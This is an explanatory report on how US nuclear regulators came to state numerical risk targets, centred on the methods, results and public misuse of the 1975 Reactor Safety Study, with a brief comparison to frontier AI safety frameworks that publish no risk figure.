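# Numerical Targets for Acceptable Risk in Nuclear Regulation, and Why AI Safety Frameworks Have None

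## What it means to put a number on acceptable risk

Regulators of dangerous technologies sometimes state in numbers how much risk they will accept. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, adopted numerical safety goals in 1986. By then, it and its predecessor had been licensing reactors for about thirty years without official numerical goals. Companies that build the most capable AI models now publish promises to keep the risk of catastrophe acceptable or low, but most of them give no figure.

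### Estimates, tolerances, goals and limits

The NRC describes the risk of a plant by listing the accidents that could happen there, each with its likelihood and consequences. Engineers often reduce the list to one figure by multiplying each accident's likelihood by its consequences and adding the products. Both the list and the figure are risk estimates, meaning calculations or judgments of how likely a harm is. A risk tolerance is the amount of risk, stated as likelihood and severity, that a decision-maker will accept. For example, a forecast of a 30 percent chance of rain is a risk estimate, while a couple planning an outdoor wedding set a risk tolerance when they decide to hire a tent if the chance goes above 10 percent. A better forecast would not help them choose that threshold, which depends on the price of the tent and how much they would mind a soaked wedding.

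A risk acceptance criterion is a rule for deciding whether an estimated risk is acceptable, and it need not contain a number. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives verbal examples, such as reducing the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, using the best available technology, or getting the consent of the people exposed. It also gives numerical examples. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

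A numerical criterion is either a goal, which is a level to aim for and judge rules by, or a limit, which nobody may exceed. For example, a driver may make it a goal to drink nothing before driving, while the law in most US states sets a limit of 0.08 percent blood alcohol, so a driver who has had one beer has missed the goal without breaking the law. British nuclear regulators treat a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million per year. Between those levels, as Koessler and colleagues explain, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

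In 1980 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts in the US, proposed something similar, according to the NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. Each of its trial criteria had an upper limit and a lower goal. For delayed cancer deaths, the limit was 10 per 10 billion kilowatt-hours, slightly more electricity than a large reactor generates in a year, and the goal was fewer than two. The committee compared this with a coal plant generating the same electricity, whose pollution would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people.

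### From one reactor to a fleet

Nuclear engineers state accident frequencies per reactor-year, meaning one reactor operating for one year. They most often quote the core damage frequency, which the NRC's glossary entry *Core damage frequency* defines as the likelihood, given a reactor's design and operation, that an accident could damage the fuel. A narrower measure, the large early release frequency, counts only accidents that release a large amount of radioactivity before people nearby can evacuate.

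One in 10,000 per reactor-year sounds remote, and for a single plant running for 40 years it amounts to a chance of about 0.4 percent. But a country with 100 such plants accumulates 100 reactor-years every calendar year:

100 reactors × 1/10,000 per reactor-year = 1/100 per year

A fleet of 100 reactors, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident per year, would have one accident a century on average. Over 30 years the fleet runs for 3,000 reactor-years, and the chance of at least one accident is 1 − (0.9999)³⁰⁰⁰, or about 26 percent, if accidents at different plants are independent.

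The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which regulated reactors before the NRC, faced this problem in the 1960s. A contractor with very little operating data concluded that a reactor would have a major accident at most once in 500 years of operation. Wellock (2021) points out in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that 1,000 reactors could then have two major accidents a year.

### Means, medians and error bands

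Analysts cannot measure the frequency of an accident that has hardly ever happened, so careful ones give an error band, the range in which they believe the true value lies. It often covers the central 90 percent of the possibilities they consider. They may also quote a single value, either the median, which has half the probability on each side, or the mean, which is the average. The two can differ a great deal for rare accidents.

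Suppose five equally credible analysts put the core damage frequency of a plant at 1, 4, 10, 35 and 200 per million reactor-years. The median is 10. The mean is 50, five times higher, because the highest estimate pulls it up; the other four are below 50. If the target were 20, the plant would pass on the median and fail on the mean.

Real estimates tend to lean the same way, since a frequency cannot fall below zero but can easily turn out ten or a hundred times higher than the best guess. Analysts often describe such estimates with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the frequency follows a bell curve. If the 95th percentile is *k* times the median, then

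σ = ln *k* / 1.645 and mean = median × exp(σ²/2).

When *k* = 10, the top of the 90 percent band is 100 times the bottom, and the mean is about 2.7 times the median. If the band widens to a factor of 1,000 around the same median, the mean rises to nine times the median. Greater uncertainty therefore makes a target for the mean harder to meet without affecting a target for the median.

When the NRC published core damage frequencies for five plants in 1990, each plant's 95th percentile was between 10 and 100 times its 5th. At Grand Gulf in Mississippi, the median was around one in a million per reactor-year, but the 95th percentile was above one in 100,000. The analysts warned against checking such a result against a goal by simply comparing two numbers. They preferred to ask how much of the distribution lies below the goal. If the median falls exactly on the goal, the plant has a 50 percent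 probability of meeting it. The study had left out some kinds of accident, which its error bands therefore did not cover, so the analysts also advised caution with any frequency below one in 100,000.

### US licensing before 1975

Early US licensing used almost none of this. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 called for "adequate protection" of public health and safety, and Congress left the AEC to decide what that meant. The AEC asked for reasonable assurance that a plant could run without undue risk to the public.

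Its engineers judged this by choosing a set of serious accidents, called design-basis accidents, making pessimistic assumptions about each, and requiring the plant to withstand them. For a loss of coolant, according to *Draft Summary of ATWS Value-Impact Analyses* (Ernst, 1978), designers had to assume a range of pipe breaks, the loss of either on-site or off-site power, and the failure of one active component. The rule did not consider how likely that combination was. The individual rules were based on defence in depth, the principle of placing several independent barriers between the fuel and the public, with the containment building as the last.

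The method was easy to understand and enforce, but industry complained that it made plants needlessly expensive. *Anticipated Transients Without Scram for Light Water Reactors* (1978), a staff report from the AEC's successor, the NRC, says that people could exaggerate how conservative the method was, because each accident in the rules might be very improbable while the combined probability of all such accident sequences could be much larger. It adds that the AEC had needed some notion of probability all along to decide which accidents were too unlikely to design against.

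The risk from those excluded accidents was the residual risk. The AEC accepted some of it with every licence but did not calculate how much. The NRC acknowledges in its history that the AEC also did not directly address the question "how safe is safe enough?" No method existed for calculating the overall risk of a US power reactor until the Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

The AEC had tried to find the number before that. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage. After polling experts, the AEC put the probability at around one in a million per reactor-year, but conceded that "no one knows now or will ever know" its exact magnitude. An update in the mid-1960s produced the figure of one in 500 years and a second estimate, partly based on judgment, of one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion. Wellock remarks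 that even at the pessimistic end of that range, a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had just one accident. The regulatory staff found the estimates useless, and the AEC did not publish the results.

In 1966, reviewers of two large new reactors recognised that a molten core might break through the containment building. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalled that engineers had until then counted on containment to keep the radioactivity in, whatever happened inside. Now they had to argue that a severe accident was possible but so improbable that reactors still counted as safe. That argument requires an estimate of the accident's probability and some idea of how low it must be.

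### Farmer's line and one in a million

F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority proposed a numerical limit on acceptable risk in 1967. He thought design-basis accidents were arbitrary and wanted to consider the full range of possible accidents, each with its own frequency and consequences. He plotted the frequency of accidents against their size, measured by the amount of radioactive iodine-131 released, and drew a line above which an accident was too frequent for its size.

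The slope of Farmer's line reflected a value judgment. Griesmeyer and Okrent, in *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria*, give it as −1.5 on logarithmic scales, so an accident releasing ten times as much iodine had to be about 32 times rarer. If Farmer had cared only about expected harm, ten times rarer would have been enough. He made the line steeper because he believed the public minded one large accident more than many small ones. Later British papers changed the slope to −1, which removed the extra weight on large accidents. Farmer also suggested an overall criterion of less than 0.01 premature deaths per reactor-year. The line itself took no account of how many people lived near the plant, so the same release could satisfy it at a remote site and at a crowded one.

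In the United States the preferred figure was simpler, one in a million. In 1950, before the country had a commercial reactor, the committee advising the AEC said that a probability of disaster that low would dispel its worries. In 1973 the AEC's regulatory staff suggested that a serious accident should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, and in 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards proposed the same frequency to Congress as an interim criterion. But the Advisory Committee's standard was much more permissive because it applied to worse accidents. The staff meant an accident that caused a radiation dose above the siting guidelines, 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid, while the Advisory Committee meant one with consequences like those of a mid-sized jet airliner crash.

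The NRC staff wrote in April 1978 that the figure's "genesis is unclear", although it was in wide use. Two months earlier, Ernst had circulated a draft that explained the 1973 version. The staff had wanted no more than one serious accident in 1,000 years nationwide and had assumed that 1,000 reactors would eventually be running, so they divided the accident rate by the number of reactors to get a limit for each one. The draft added that the fleet might be closer to 500 by the year 2000, which on the same reasoning would have allowed each reactor twice the accident frequency. The figure had been around since 1950, so the staff may have used this calculation more to justify a familiar number than to derive it.

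Setting the number was easier than showing that a plant met it. The 1973 proposal grew out of a dispute over what happens when a routine disturbance, such as a loss of feedwater, requires an emergency shutdown and the control rods fail to go in. The staff allotted this accident a tenth of the total, or one in 10 million per reactor-year. General Electric estimated its odds at less than one in 400 trillion, while the AEC's figure for the failure of a shutdown system was one in 1,000. Much of the argument was about common-cause failure, in which one event disables several supposedly independent systems. If four relays each fail independently once in 1,000 attempts, all four fail together once in a trillion. That calculation does not hold if all four share a manufacturing defect, and such a defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany.

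Experience could not settle the matter either, because even with no failures, it would take about 30 million reactor-years to show with 95 percent confidence that the frequency was below one in 10 million. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* compares the AEC's position to having a speed limit sign but no speedometers or radar guns.

By 1978 the NRC staff had nearly 700 reactor-years of records, which included one potential shutdown failure. From these they estimated that the accident would occur about twice in 10,000 reactor-years, some 2,000 times more often than the 1973 objective allowed. They recommended design changes and also relaxed the objective for this accident to one in a million. They called the new figure an "aiming point", which in this report's terms is a goal, not a limit. They wrote that choosing such objectives requires subjective judgments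 that are "properly societal decisions".

### The same choice in AI

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for managing catastrophic risks from its most capable AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates such models, counts twelve developers with such a policy in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which describes the policies' purpose as keeping risks "at an acceptable level". Nine of the twelve rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, at which the developer must add safeguards. These thresholds stand in for levels of risk and are easier to test, but Koessler and colleagues call them an imperfect proxy because the risk also depends on how many people would misuse the model and how well society has prepared. Engineers could likewise check the old reactor rules,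 which also left the residual risk unstated. Developers have a reason for leaving it unstated, since estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable and a figure might suggest more precision than the evidence allows. But a developer that releases a model accepts some level of risk whether or not it names one. Leaving out the number may be an honest response to this uncertainty, or it may hide how much risk the developer has decided that other people will bear.

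## The 1975 Reactor Safety Study: how it calculated accident risk

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (October 1975), also known as WASH-1400, estimated how often accidents at US nuclear plants would melt the reactor core, how many people they would kill and how much damage they would do. It was the first probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of a nuclear power plant. In a PRA, analysts list the ways an accident could unfold, estimate the frequency and consequences of each, and add up the results.

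### Why the AEC commissioned the study

The AEC, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, commissioned the study largely to replace the Brookhaven estimate of 1957. Opponents of nuclear power often cited that estimate of 3,400 deaths, and the AEC had not calculated the probability of such an accident. The unpublished update of the 1960s raised the estimate to perhaps 45,000 deaths. According to Wellock, the AEC refused to give the update to Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska but promised him a new study. It planned to spend about $200,000 on the study and assign a few people to it. The regulatory staff, who already had dozens of licence applications to review, made no progress on it.

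The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also pressed the AEC for an estimate. The AEC left the worst class of accidents out of its environmental impact statements because it judged their probability to be about one in 100 million, and the EPA wanted more than a judgment. Meanwhile, Saul Levine, an AEC employee on loan to the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC, recommended that the committee request a study of both the probabilities and the consequences of major accidents. In December 1971, the committee's staff told the AEC to start the study.

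With its credibility in doubt, the AEC hired an outsider to lead the work. Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, served part-time while Levine ran the project from day to day. The study began in the summer of 1972 and took three years, with about 60 people, plus consultants, and 70 person-years of effort. The team put the cost at about $4 million, although the NRC's short history, *The Reactor Safety Study*, gives $3 million.

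Some people at the AEC doubted that anyone could calculate accident risk. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser who met Rasmussen in March 1972 to plan the work, asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Many earlier estimates of failure rates had been far below any seen in practice. Rasmussen warned that the result would be imprecise. The AEC's written instructions of August 1972 conceded that a complete analysis of rare accidents was probably not possible with existing knowledge.

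The AEC's general manager hoped the study would supersede the Brookhaven report. But James Ramey, an influential commissioner who strongly supported nuclear power, did not want Rasmussen to study consequences until he had convincing probabilities. "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it," Ramey said. He gave way in May 1973, after Rasmussen offered a rough estimate of one in a million for a core melt with serious health effects. Rasmussen's team had done little of the detailed analysis by then, and Wellock describes the figure as based more on judgment than on method.

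### Event trees

The Reactor Safety Study first identified where a plant keeps its radioactivity. Most of it is in the core, and a large amount can escape only if the fuel melts. This can happen even after the reactor is shut down, because the radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat. Without cooling, this decay heat is enough to melt the core.

The team sorted the events that could start such an accident, called initiating events, into two kinds. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe or some other part of the cooling system breaks and the water escapes. The team expected a break more than six inches across about once in 10,000 reactor-years, and a leak of half an inch to two inches about once in 1,000. The other kind, a transient, is a disturbance that requires the reactor to shut down, such as losing power from the grid. Each plant had about ten shutdowns a year, nearly all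 of them harmless.

For each important initiating event, the team drew an event tree, a diagram that lists the safety systems in the order the plant needs them and branches at each one into success or failure. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence. Its frequency is the frequency of the initiating event multiplied by the probability of each success or failure along the path.

As a small example, take a large pipe break, with the team's frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Suppose that emergency cooling fails once in every 1,000 times the plant needs it, and that the containment building also fails once in 1,000 times. These two probabilities are invented, but most of the safety systems that the team analysed had failure probabilities between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The tree has four paths:

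| Emergency cooling | Containment | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Holds | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Works | Fails | About 1 in 10 million |
| Fails | Holds | About 1 in 10 million |
| Fails | Fails | 1 in 10 billion |

The last path is the one that would release a lot of radioactivity:

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000,000

A fleet of 100 such reactors would have this accident once in 100 million years.

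### Fault trees, failure data and human error

Too few failures of emergency cooling systems had been observed to measure how reliable the systems were. The Reactor Safety Study therefore calculated most system failure probabilities with fault trees, a method that Bell Labs had developed in 1962 for the US ballistic missile programme. A fault tree works backward from a failure to its possible causes, unlike an event tree, which works forward from an initiating event to its possible outcomes.

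The NRC report illustrates this with the electricity supply for a plant's safety systems. The pumps need alternating current, and the controls that switch it on need direct current. Losing either disables the supply, so the analyst adds the two probabilities. If each is 1 in 1,000, the supply fails about 2 times in 1,000. The plant loses its alternating current only if the grid and the plant's diesel generators both fail, so the analyst multiplies those two probabilities. The analyst continues down the tree to parts such as pumps and valves, whose failures people have counted.

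US reactors had operated for only a few hundred reactor-years, too few to supply most of these counts. The team added records from fossil-fuel power stations, chemical plants and other industries, and raised the failure rates of parts that would have to work in hot steam or intense radiation. It gave each rate as a range, with the top usually 10 or 100 times the bottom, and in a few cases 1,000 times. A computer then picked a random value from each range, calculated how often the whole system would fail, and repeated this many times. This method, called Monte Carlo simulation, produced a distribution of results, and the team quoted the median.

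The fault trees also included human error and equipment downtime for testing and maintenance, which were important in roughly half the systems. For example, after a pipe break, the emergency pumps would first inject fresh water into the reactor and later recirculate water that had collected at the bottom of the building. Operators had to realign the system between the two phases, and the probability that recirculation would fail depended largely on how likely they were to do this correctly.

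Two systems had failed often enough to check the method, and the predicted failure rates were within about a factor of two of the observed ones. This was encouraging evidence for the fault trees of individual systems, but the team could not check its frequencies for whole accident sequences in the same way, because no commercial US reactor of this type had had a core melt.

### When one cause disables two systems

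The figure of 1 in 10 billion in the pipe-break example is correct only if emergency cooling and containment fail independently. Suppose instead that both depend on the same electricity supply, which fails once in every 10,000 times they need it. Suppose also that each system still fails once in 1,000 times overall, so that testing either one alone would reveal no difference. One failure in ten now comes from the shared supply and disables both systems. The chance that both fail is

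1/10,000 + (9/10,000)² ≈ 1/10,000

The chance of the systems failing together was one in a million when they were independent. With a shared supply, the worst accident would happen once in 100 million reactor-years, which is 100 times more often than with independent systems. If all the failures came from the shared supply, it would happen 1,000 times more often than with independent systems. Adding a spare pump on the same supply would do little to help.

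This is a common-cause failure. The cause can be a defect, like the one that disabled the West German shutdown relays, a fire, or a technician who makes the same mistake on several valves. The team called these common mode failures. It regarded them as the most uncertain part of its work and dealt with them in several ways.

The Reactor Safety Study built known dependencies into its event trees. Its sample tree for a pipe break includes electric power, emergency cooling, the removal of radioactivity from the air inside the building, and containment. Four systems that can each work or fail give 16 paths. But none of the other three can work without power, so all the paths that begin with a power failure reduce to one, and this and similar simplifications leave seven. The frequency of the power-failure path is the frequency of the break multiplied by the probability of losing power. Also multiplying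 by separate failure probabilities for the other three systems would make the path look far rarer than it is.

The team also found dependencies in the designs of particular plants. At the Surry plant in Virginia, two valves in a row separated the reactor, at 2,250 pounds per square inch, from a cooling system designed for 600. One valve could stick open without anyone noticing. If the second then broke, water from the reactor would burst the low-pressure system. That would drain the reactor, disable part of its emergency cooling and let radioactivity bypass the containment building. The team estimated the frequency of this accident at 4 in a million per reactor-year and calculated that testing each valve monthly would cut it by a factor of about 20.

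The team tried to set an upper bound on the effect of dependencies it had not identified. It took unlikely sequences that required two or three failures, treated those failures as one, and checked whether this changed the total. For Surry, it started with about 130,000 conceivable sequences and eliminated those that made no physical sense. This left about 650, of which only 78 contributed much to the risk. In 51 of the 78, no more than one safety system had to fail, so a cause shared between systems could matter only in the other 27.

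Sometimes the team had to guess. It assumed that each safety system had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in an earthquake as strong as the plant's design allowed for. Two systems would then both fail in one in a million such earthquakes if their failures were independent, and in 1 in 1,000 if they always failed together. With no data to decide between these, the team took the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, about 3 in 100,000, with an uncertainty of a factor of 30 in each direction. The choice made little difference to the final result. Even if the two systems always failed together, earthquakes would melt the core of a plant on firm ground about 3 times in 10 million reactor-years, far less often than other causes.

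In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the Reactor Safety Study's treatment of common-cause failure inadequate. In its 1990 study of five plants, the NRC acknowledged that engineers had since discovered new mechanisms of common-cause failure.

### From a melted core to deaths and damage

Rasmussen's team attempted all three of the levels into which engineers now divide a PRA. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006), the first level gives the core damage frequency, the second covers how containment fails and how much radioactivity escapes, and the third estimates the harm to people and the economy.

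The Reactor Safety Study identified about 1,000 sequences that would melt a core. Since many of them involved similar physical processes, it grouped them and used a computer program to calculate how much of each of 54 radioactive isotopes would escape. It then sorted the results into release categories, seven of which covered core melts at the Surry reactor. In the worst, molten fuel falls into water and causes a steam explosion that breaks open the containment building, releasing about 70 percent of the core's iodine. The study estimated the probability of this at about one in a million per reactor-year. In the mildest, the core melts down through the floor and the soil traps most of the radioactivity, so about 0.002 percent of the iodine escapes. The study estimated that this was more than 40 times as likely as the worst case.

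What happens next depends on the wind and on who lives downwind. The team took 90 samples of weather from records at six typical sites and modelled how the radioactive cloud would spread in each. It divided the land around the sites into 16 wedges and used census data to count the people in them. For each combination it multiplied three probabilities:

P(release) × P(weather) × P(population exposed)

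The computer did this for 140,000 combinations. The Reactor Safety Study assumed that people living downwind within about 25 miles would evacuate. It then estimated the harm from radiation doses. For example, a whole-body dose of 320 rads would kill almost no one within a year, 510 rads would kill half the people exposed, and 750 rads would kill almost all of them. For cancer, the team's medical advisers recommended assuming that low doses received slowly do less harm per unit of radiation than high doses. The cost of an accident included evacuating and rehousing people, cleaning up land and destroying contaminated crops.

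This chain of multiplications made the calculated probability of the worst accidents very low. Such an accident required the largest kind of release, which would follow somewhat less than a tenth of core melts; the worst weather, which occurs less than a tenth of the time; and a wind blowing towards one of the most crowded wedges, which make up less than a hundredth of the total. Together these conditions would hold in fewer than 1 in 10,000 core melts.

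### The results

The team estimated that a reactor would have a core melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. With the 100 reactors expected to be running by about 1980, this meant a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt somewhere each year. Most core melts would kill nobody in the short term. The table shows the consequences that an accident at one reactor would exceed at each level of probability. Early deaths are those within about a year, while the cancer deaths would occur every year for about 30 years.

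| Chance per reactor-year | Early deaths | Early illnesses | Cancer deaths per year | Property damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | Under 1 | Under 1 | Under 1 | Under $100 million |
| 1 in 1 million | Under 1 | 300 | 170 | $900 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 110 | 3,000 | 460 | $3 billion |
| 1 in 100 million | 900 | 14,000 | 860 | $8 billion |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3,300 | 45,000 | 1,500 | $14 billion |

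In the worst case, 1,500 cancer deaths a year for 30 years would add up to about 45,000, many more than the 3,300 early deaths. The study's figures also imply that, on average, each year that 100 reactors operate would cause about 0.003 early deaths and about two eventual deaths from cancer, or 700 times as many.

The team estimated that its probabilities could be too high or too low by a factor of five, and its numbers of early deaths by a factor of four. Cancer deaths could be anywhere from a sixth of the estimate to three times it. If the factor of five also applies to the frequency of a core melt, the range runs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year. If that range is a 90 percent band around the median of a lognormal distribution, the mean is about 1.6 times the median, or roughly 1 in 12,000. Lewis and colleagues were certain that the error bands were too narrow, but could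 not say by how much.

The estimated frequency of a core melt surprised even Rasmussen. Engineers had long thought of a meltdown as a one-in-a-million event, but his team estimated the chance at 1 in 17,000 in the draft it published in August 1974, about 60 times higher. The old figure was closer to the estimate for accidents that kill many people quickly. In the final report, the chance of an accident with ten or more early deaths was about 1 in 3 million per reactor-year, so only about 1 core melt in 170 would be that deadly.

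The causes were also unexpected. Regulators had designed their emergency cooling rules around the sudden break of a large pipe, but at Surry such breaks caused only about a twentieth of the estimated core melts. Leaks of half an inch to two inches caused about a third. They were ten times as frequent as large breaks, and the high-pressure cooling system used for them was not much more reliable than the low-pressure system for large breaks.

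Transients mattered at Surry as well, especially the loss of outside power. The plant would lose it about once in five years. The backup system for removing heat would then fail 1.5 times in 10,000, and one time in five the outside power would not return within about an hour:

0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2 = 6 in a million per reactor-year

In about half of these cases, the power would stay off long enough to disable the systems that protect containment. Small leaks would cause more core melts, but most of those would end with the core melting into the ground. The long power cuts and the faulty pair of valves were much more likely to cause a large release into the air.

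At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, the other plant studied, nearly all the risk came from transients. The reactor would shut down about ten times a year, and each time there was a 1.6 in a million chance that every system for removing the decay heat would fail. This gave about 16 core melts per million reactor-years. Another 10 or so came from the reactor failing to shut down, the accident General Electric and the AEC had disagreed widely about. Pipe breaks of all sizes contributed very little.

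### Two plants and no risk tolerance

The team used two plants, Surry and Peach Bottom, to represent all 100 reactors in the fleet. It chose them because they were the largest plants of their two types that were about to start operating. To estimate the fleet's total risk, it averaged the two plants' results, giving Surry's twice the weight because the fleet would have about twice as many reactors of its type, and multiplied by 100. It used population data from all 68 sites where the 100 reactors stood or would stand.

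The team believed that this would overstate the risk, because engineers had begun designing both plants in 1966 and the AEC had tightened its requirements since then. For the same reason, the team warned against applying its results to more than 100 reactors or beyond the next five to ten years. But some of the main risks it found came from details that other plants might not share. Surry's backup heat removal was less reliable partly because two reactors shared one of the emergency diesel generators, an arrangement that the AEC had started to discourage. Another plant might have a different weakness instead, which nobody would find without studying that plant.

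The totals also left out sabotage, because the team found no convincing way to estimate how likely it was. The team checked the risk from fire only roughly. After an electrical cable fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, it estimated that similar fires would cause about one core melt in 100,000 reactor-years, a fifth of the total from all other causes. It judged this to be within the uncertainty of its other results. It also acknowledged that there was no way to prove it had thought of every important accident.

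The study team calculated the size of the risk and compared it with other dangers, but did not set a risk tolerance. It wrote that deciding how much risk to accept would take "a broader segment of society". Its conclusions were not completely neutral, however. It predicted that some readers would want to use the results to change reactor designs or set numerical safety standards, but said that if the risks were as small as it had found, such steps might be unnecessary and could even be self-defeating.

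## How the study was used to reassure, and why its summary was disowned

The full Reactor Safety Study was nearly a foot thick, and most policymakers and members of the public read only its short executive summary. In it, the NRC compared reactor accidents with car crashes, hurricanes and other familiar dangers. The comparisons made nuclear power look extremely safe, and its supporters repeated them for several years. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

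### Lightning, air crashes and meteorites

The summary contained a table of Americans' chances of dying in various kinds of accident. Most of the figures came from national statistics for 1969. The figure for reactors was the study team's estimate for someone living near a reactor, assuming 100 were running.

| Cause of death | Chance per person per year |
|---|---|
| All accidents | 1 in 1,600 |
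| Motor vehicles | 1 in 4,000 |
| Drowning | 1 in 30,000 |
| Air travel | 1 in 100,000 |
| Lightning | 1 in 2 million |
| Tornadoes | 1 in 2.5 million |
| Reactor accidents | 1 in 5 billion |

On these figures, lightning was 2,500 times more likely than a reactor accident to kill someone. Graphs in the summary also compared the 100 reactors with air crashes, dam failures, earthquakes and other non-nuclear events. These events were about 10,000 times more likely than the reactors to kill large numbers of people, and about 1,000 times more likely to cause very expensive damage.

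The reactor figures covered only people who would die soon after an accident. A footnote disclosed this and justified it on the grounds that air crashes and hurricanes also kill people at once and nobody had data on their delayed effects. The table itself carried no such warning. The study team had estimated about 700 times as many eventual deaths from cancer as early deaths. If all those cancers had occurred in the same population, each person's risk would have been about 1 in 7 million, which is still lower than the risk from lightning, but by a factor of three or four instead of 2,500. The wind would spread the cancers over more people, which would lower each person's risk but not the number of deaths.

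The summary did mention cancer, saying that even a large accident would raise the cancer rate by too little to detect easily. But an increase that is hard to detect can still involve many deaths, about 45,000 over 30 years in the study's worst case. The graphs counted contaminated land only as part of the cost of property damage, though a later question-and-answer section said that people might have to leave an area of up to about 290 square miles in the largest accident. Notes under the graphs said that the probabilities could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, but the table gave a figure with no range.

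People remembered the study's comparison with meteorites. In January 1979, Jim Lehrer introduced *Nuclear Reactors*, a television discussion on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, by saying that the study had put the chance of a serious accident at about the same as that of a meteor hitting a city, or once in a million years. With 100 reactors, that matches the study's estimate for an accident that would quickly kill 900 or more people. But the team had expected a core melt somewhere in the country about once in 200 years, 5,000 times as often. At the same one-in-a-million yearly probability as the 900 early deaths, it had also estimated 860 cancer deaths a year, or about 26,000 over 30 years.

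### How officials, industry and Congress used it

Officials drew reassurance from the study before it was final. In *Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, Muntzing, the AEC's director of regulation, told Rasmussen that the draft was too optimistic about some consequences of accidents, but he and his staff agreed with its main conclusion that the risk was very low and smaller than most other risks people face.

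By November 1974, the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, were accusing the AEC of misusing the draft. The Harvard Crimson's *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC* (1974) quotes their complaint that the study's limitations and uncertainties had "dwindled and vanished" whenever the AEC summarised it for the public.

The Harvard Crimson reported that Congress would take the study into account when it considered renewing the Price-Anderson Act, which limits how much companies have to pay after a nuclear accident. When Congress postponed the debate, Daniel Ford of the Union of Concerned Scientists took the delay as a sign that criticism of the study was having an effect. Congress renewed the Act in 1975. Morris Udall, an Arizona Democrat who chaired the House committee overseeing nuclear policy, later told The MacNeil/Lehrer Report that supporters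 had used the study to help pass the renewal. He thought this was improper because they had presented the study as strong assurance that nobody needed to worry. Lehrer also said that supporters had cited the study. Both men were speaking more than three years after the vote, and neither gave details or said that the study had decided the outcome.

Lehrer described the study as a major reference point for the nuclear industry too. John Taylor, who ran the reactor division of Westinghouse, one of the largest manufacturers, played down its importance. He said the industry's safety standards were older than the study and nobody had relaxed them since, although the estimates, taken literally, would have justified relaxing them.

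The NRC had also vouched for the summary. In late 1978 the commissioners had their staff search past letters and licensing decisions for uses of the study. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Briefing on Use of WASH-1400 by NRC Staff* (1978), a transcript of the meeting where they discussed the results, refers to a letter that had called the summary "a fair and accurate explanation" of the full study in laymen's terms. The staff had found many other references to the summary, not all as favourable, and conceded some misuse.

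Much of the NRC's use of the study was more technical. Lewis and colleagues reported that the agency's engineers applied the study's methods to backup power systems, floating nuclear plants and containers for spent fuel, and used its models to compare possible reactor sites. These uses did not depend on whether a reactor was less dangerous than lightning.

### The Union of Concerned Scientists and the charge of dishonesty

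Not all the critics thought the study was far wrong. William Rowe of the EPA, whose presentation to a working group is on record at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had only two major disagreements with it. The EPA's estimates were four times the study's for cancer deaths and ten times the study's for the chance that one type of reactor would fail to shut down. The agency also worried that people would misuse the results.

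The Union of Concerned Scientists was much more hostile. It assembled 13 people to write a 200-page critique, *The risks of nuclear power reactors* (1977). The preface warned that the most ambitious plans would take the country from 63 nuclear plants to as many as 1,000 by 2000, with almost everyone living near at least one. *Cambridge-Based Scientists Predict Nuclear Related Deaths* (Brown, 1977) reported the group's forecast that a large nuclear programme would cause more than 14,000 deaths from accidents before 2000.

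The Reactor Safety Study's averages imply a far lower total. If the number of reactors had grown steadily from 63 to 1,000, they would have run for about 12,000 reactor-years by 2000. At two eventual deaths per 100 reactor-years, that comes to about 250 deaths. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 50, though the comparison is rough because Rasmussen's team had warned against applying its results to so many reactors or so far into the future.

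The group also questioned the study team's honesty. It had used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain internal AEC documents, including two memos about quality assurance, the checks that a plant's builders and operators have followed its design. E. Gilbert, a member of the study team, had set out two ways of covering the subject. The team could look only for evidence that the checks worked (Approach A) or examine the defects that inspectors had found (Approach B). Gilbert preferred B, but pointed out that audits record mostly bad news and that an objective reader might wonder whether the truth was even worse. The team drafted a long section on quality assurance, but the final report left it out.

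Ford told the NRC's review group that the team had deliberately avoided information that might make reactors look unreliable. *The Nuclear Blowdown*, an undated Friends of the Earth flyer, went further and claimed that the documents plainly showed the study was "deliberately skewed" towards a conclusion chosen in advance.

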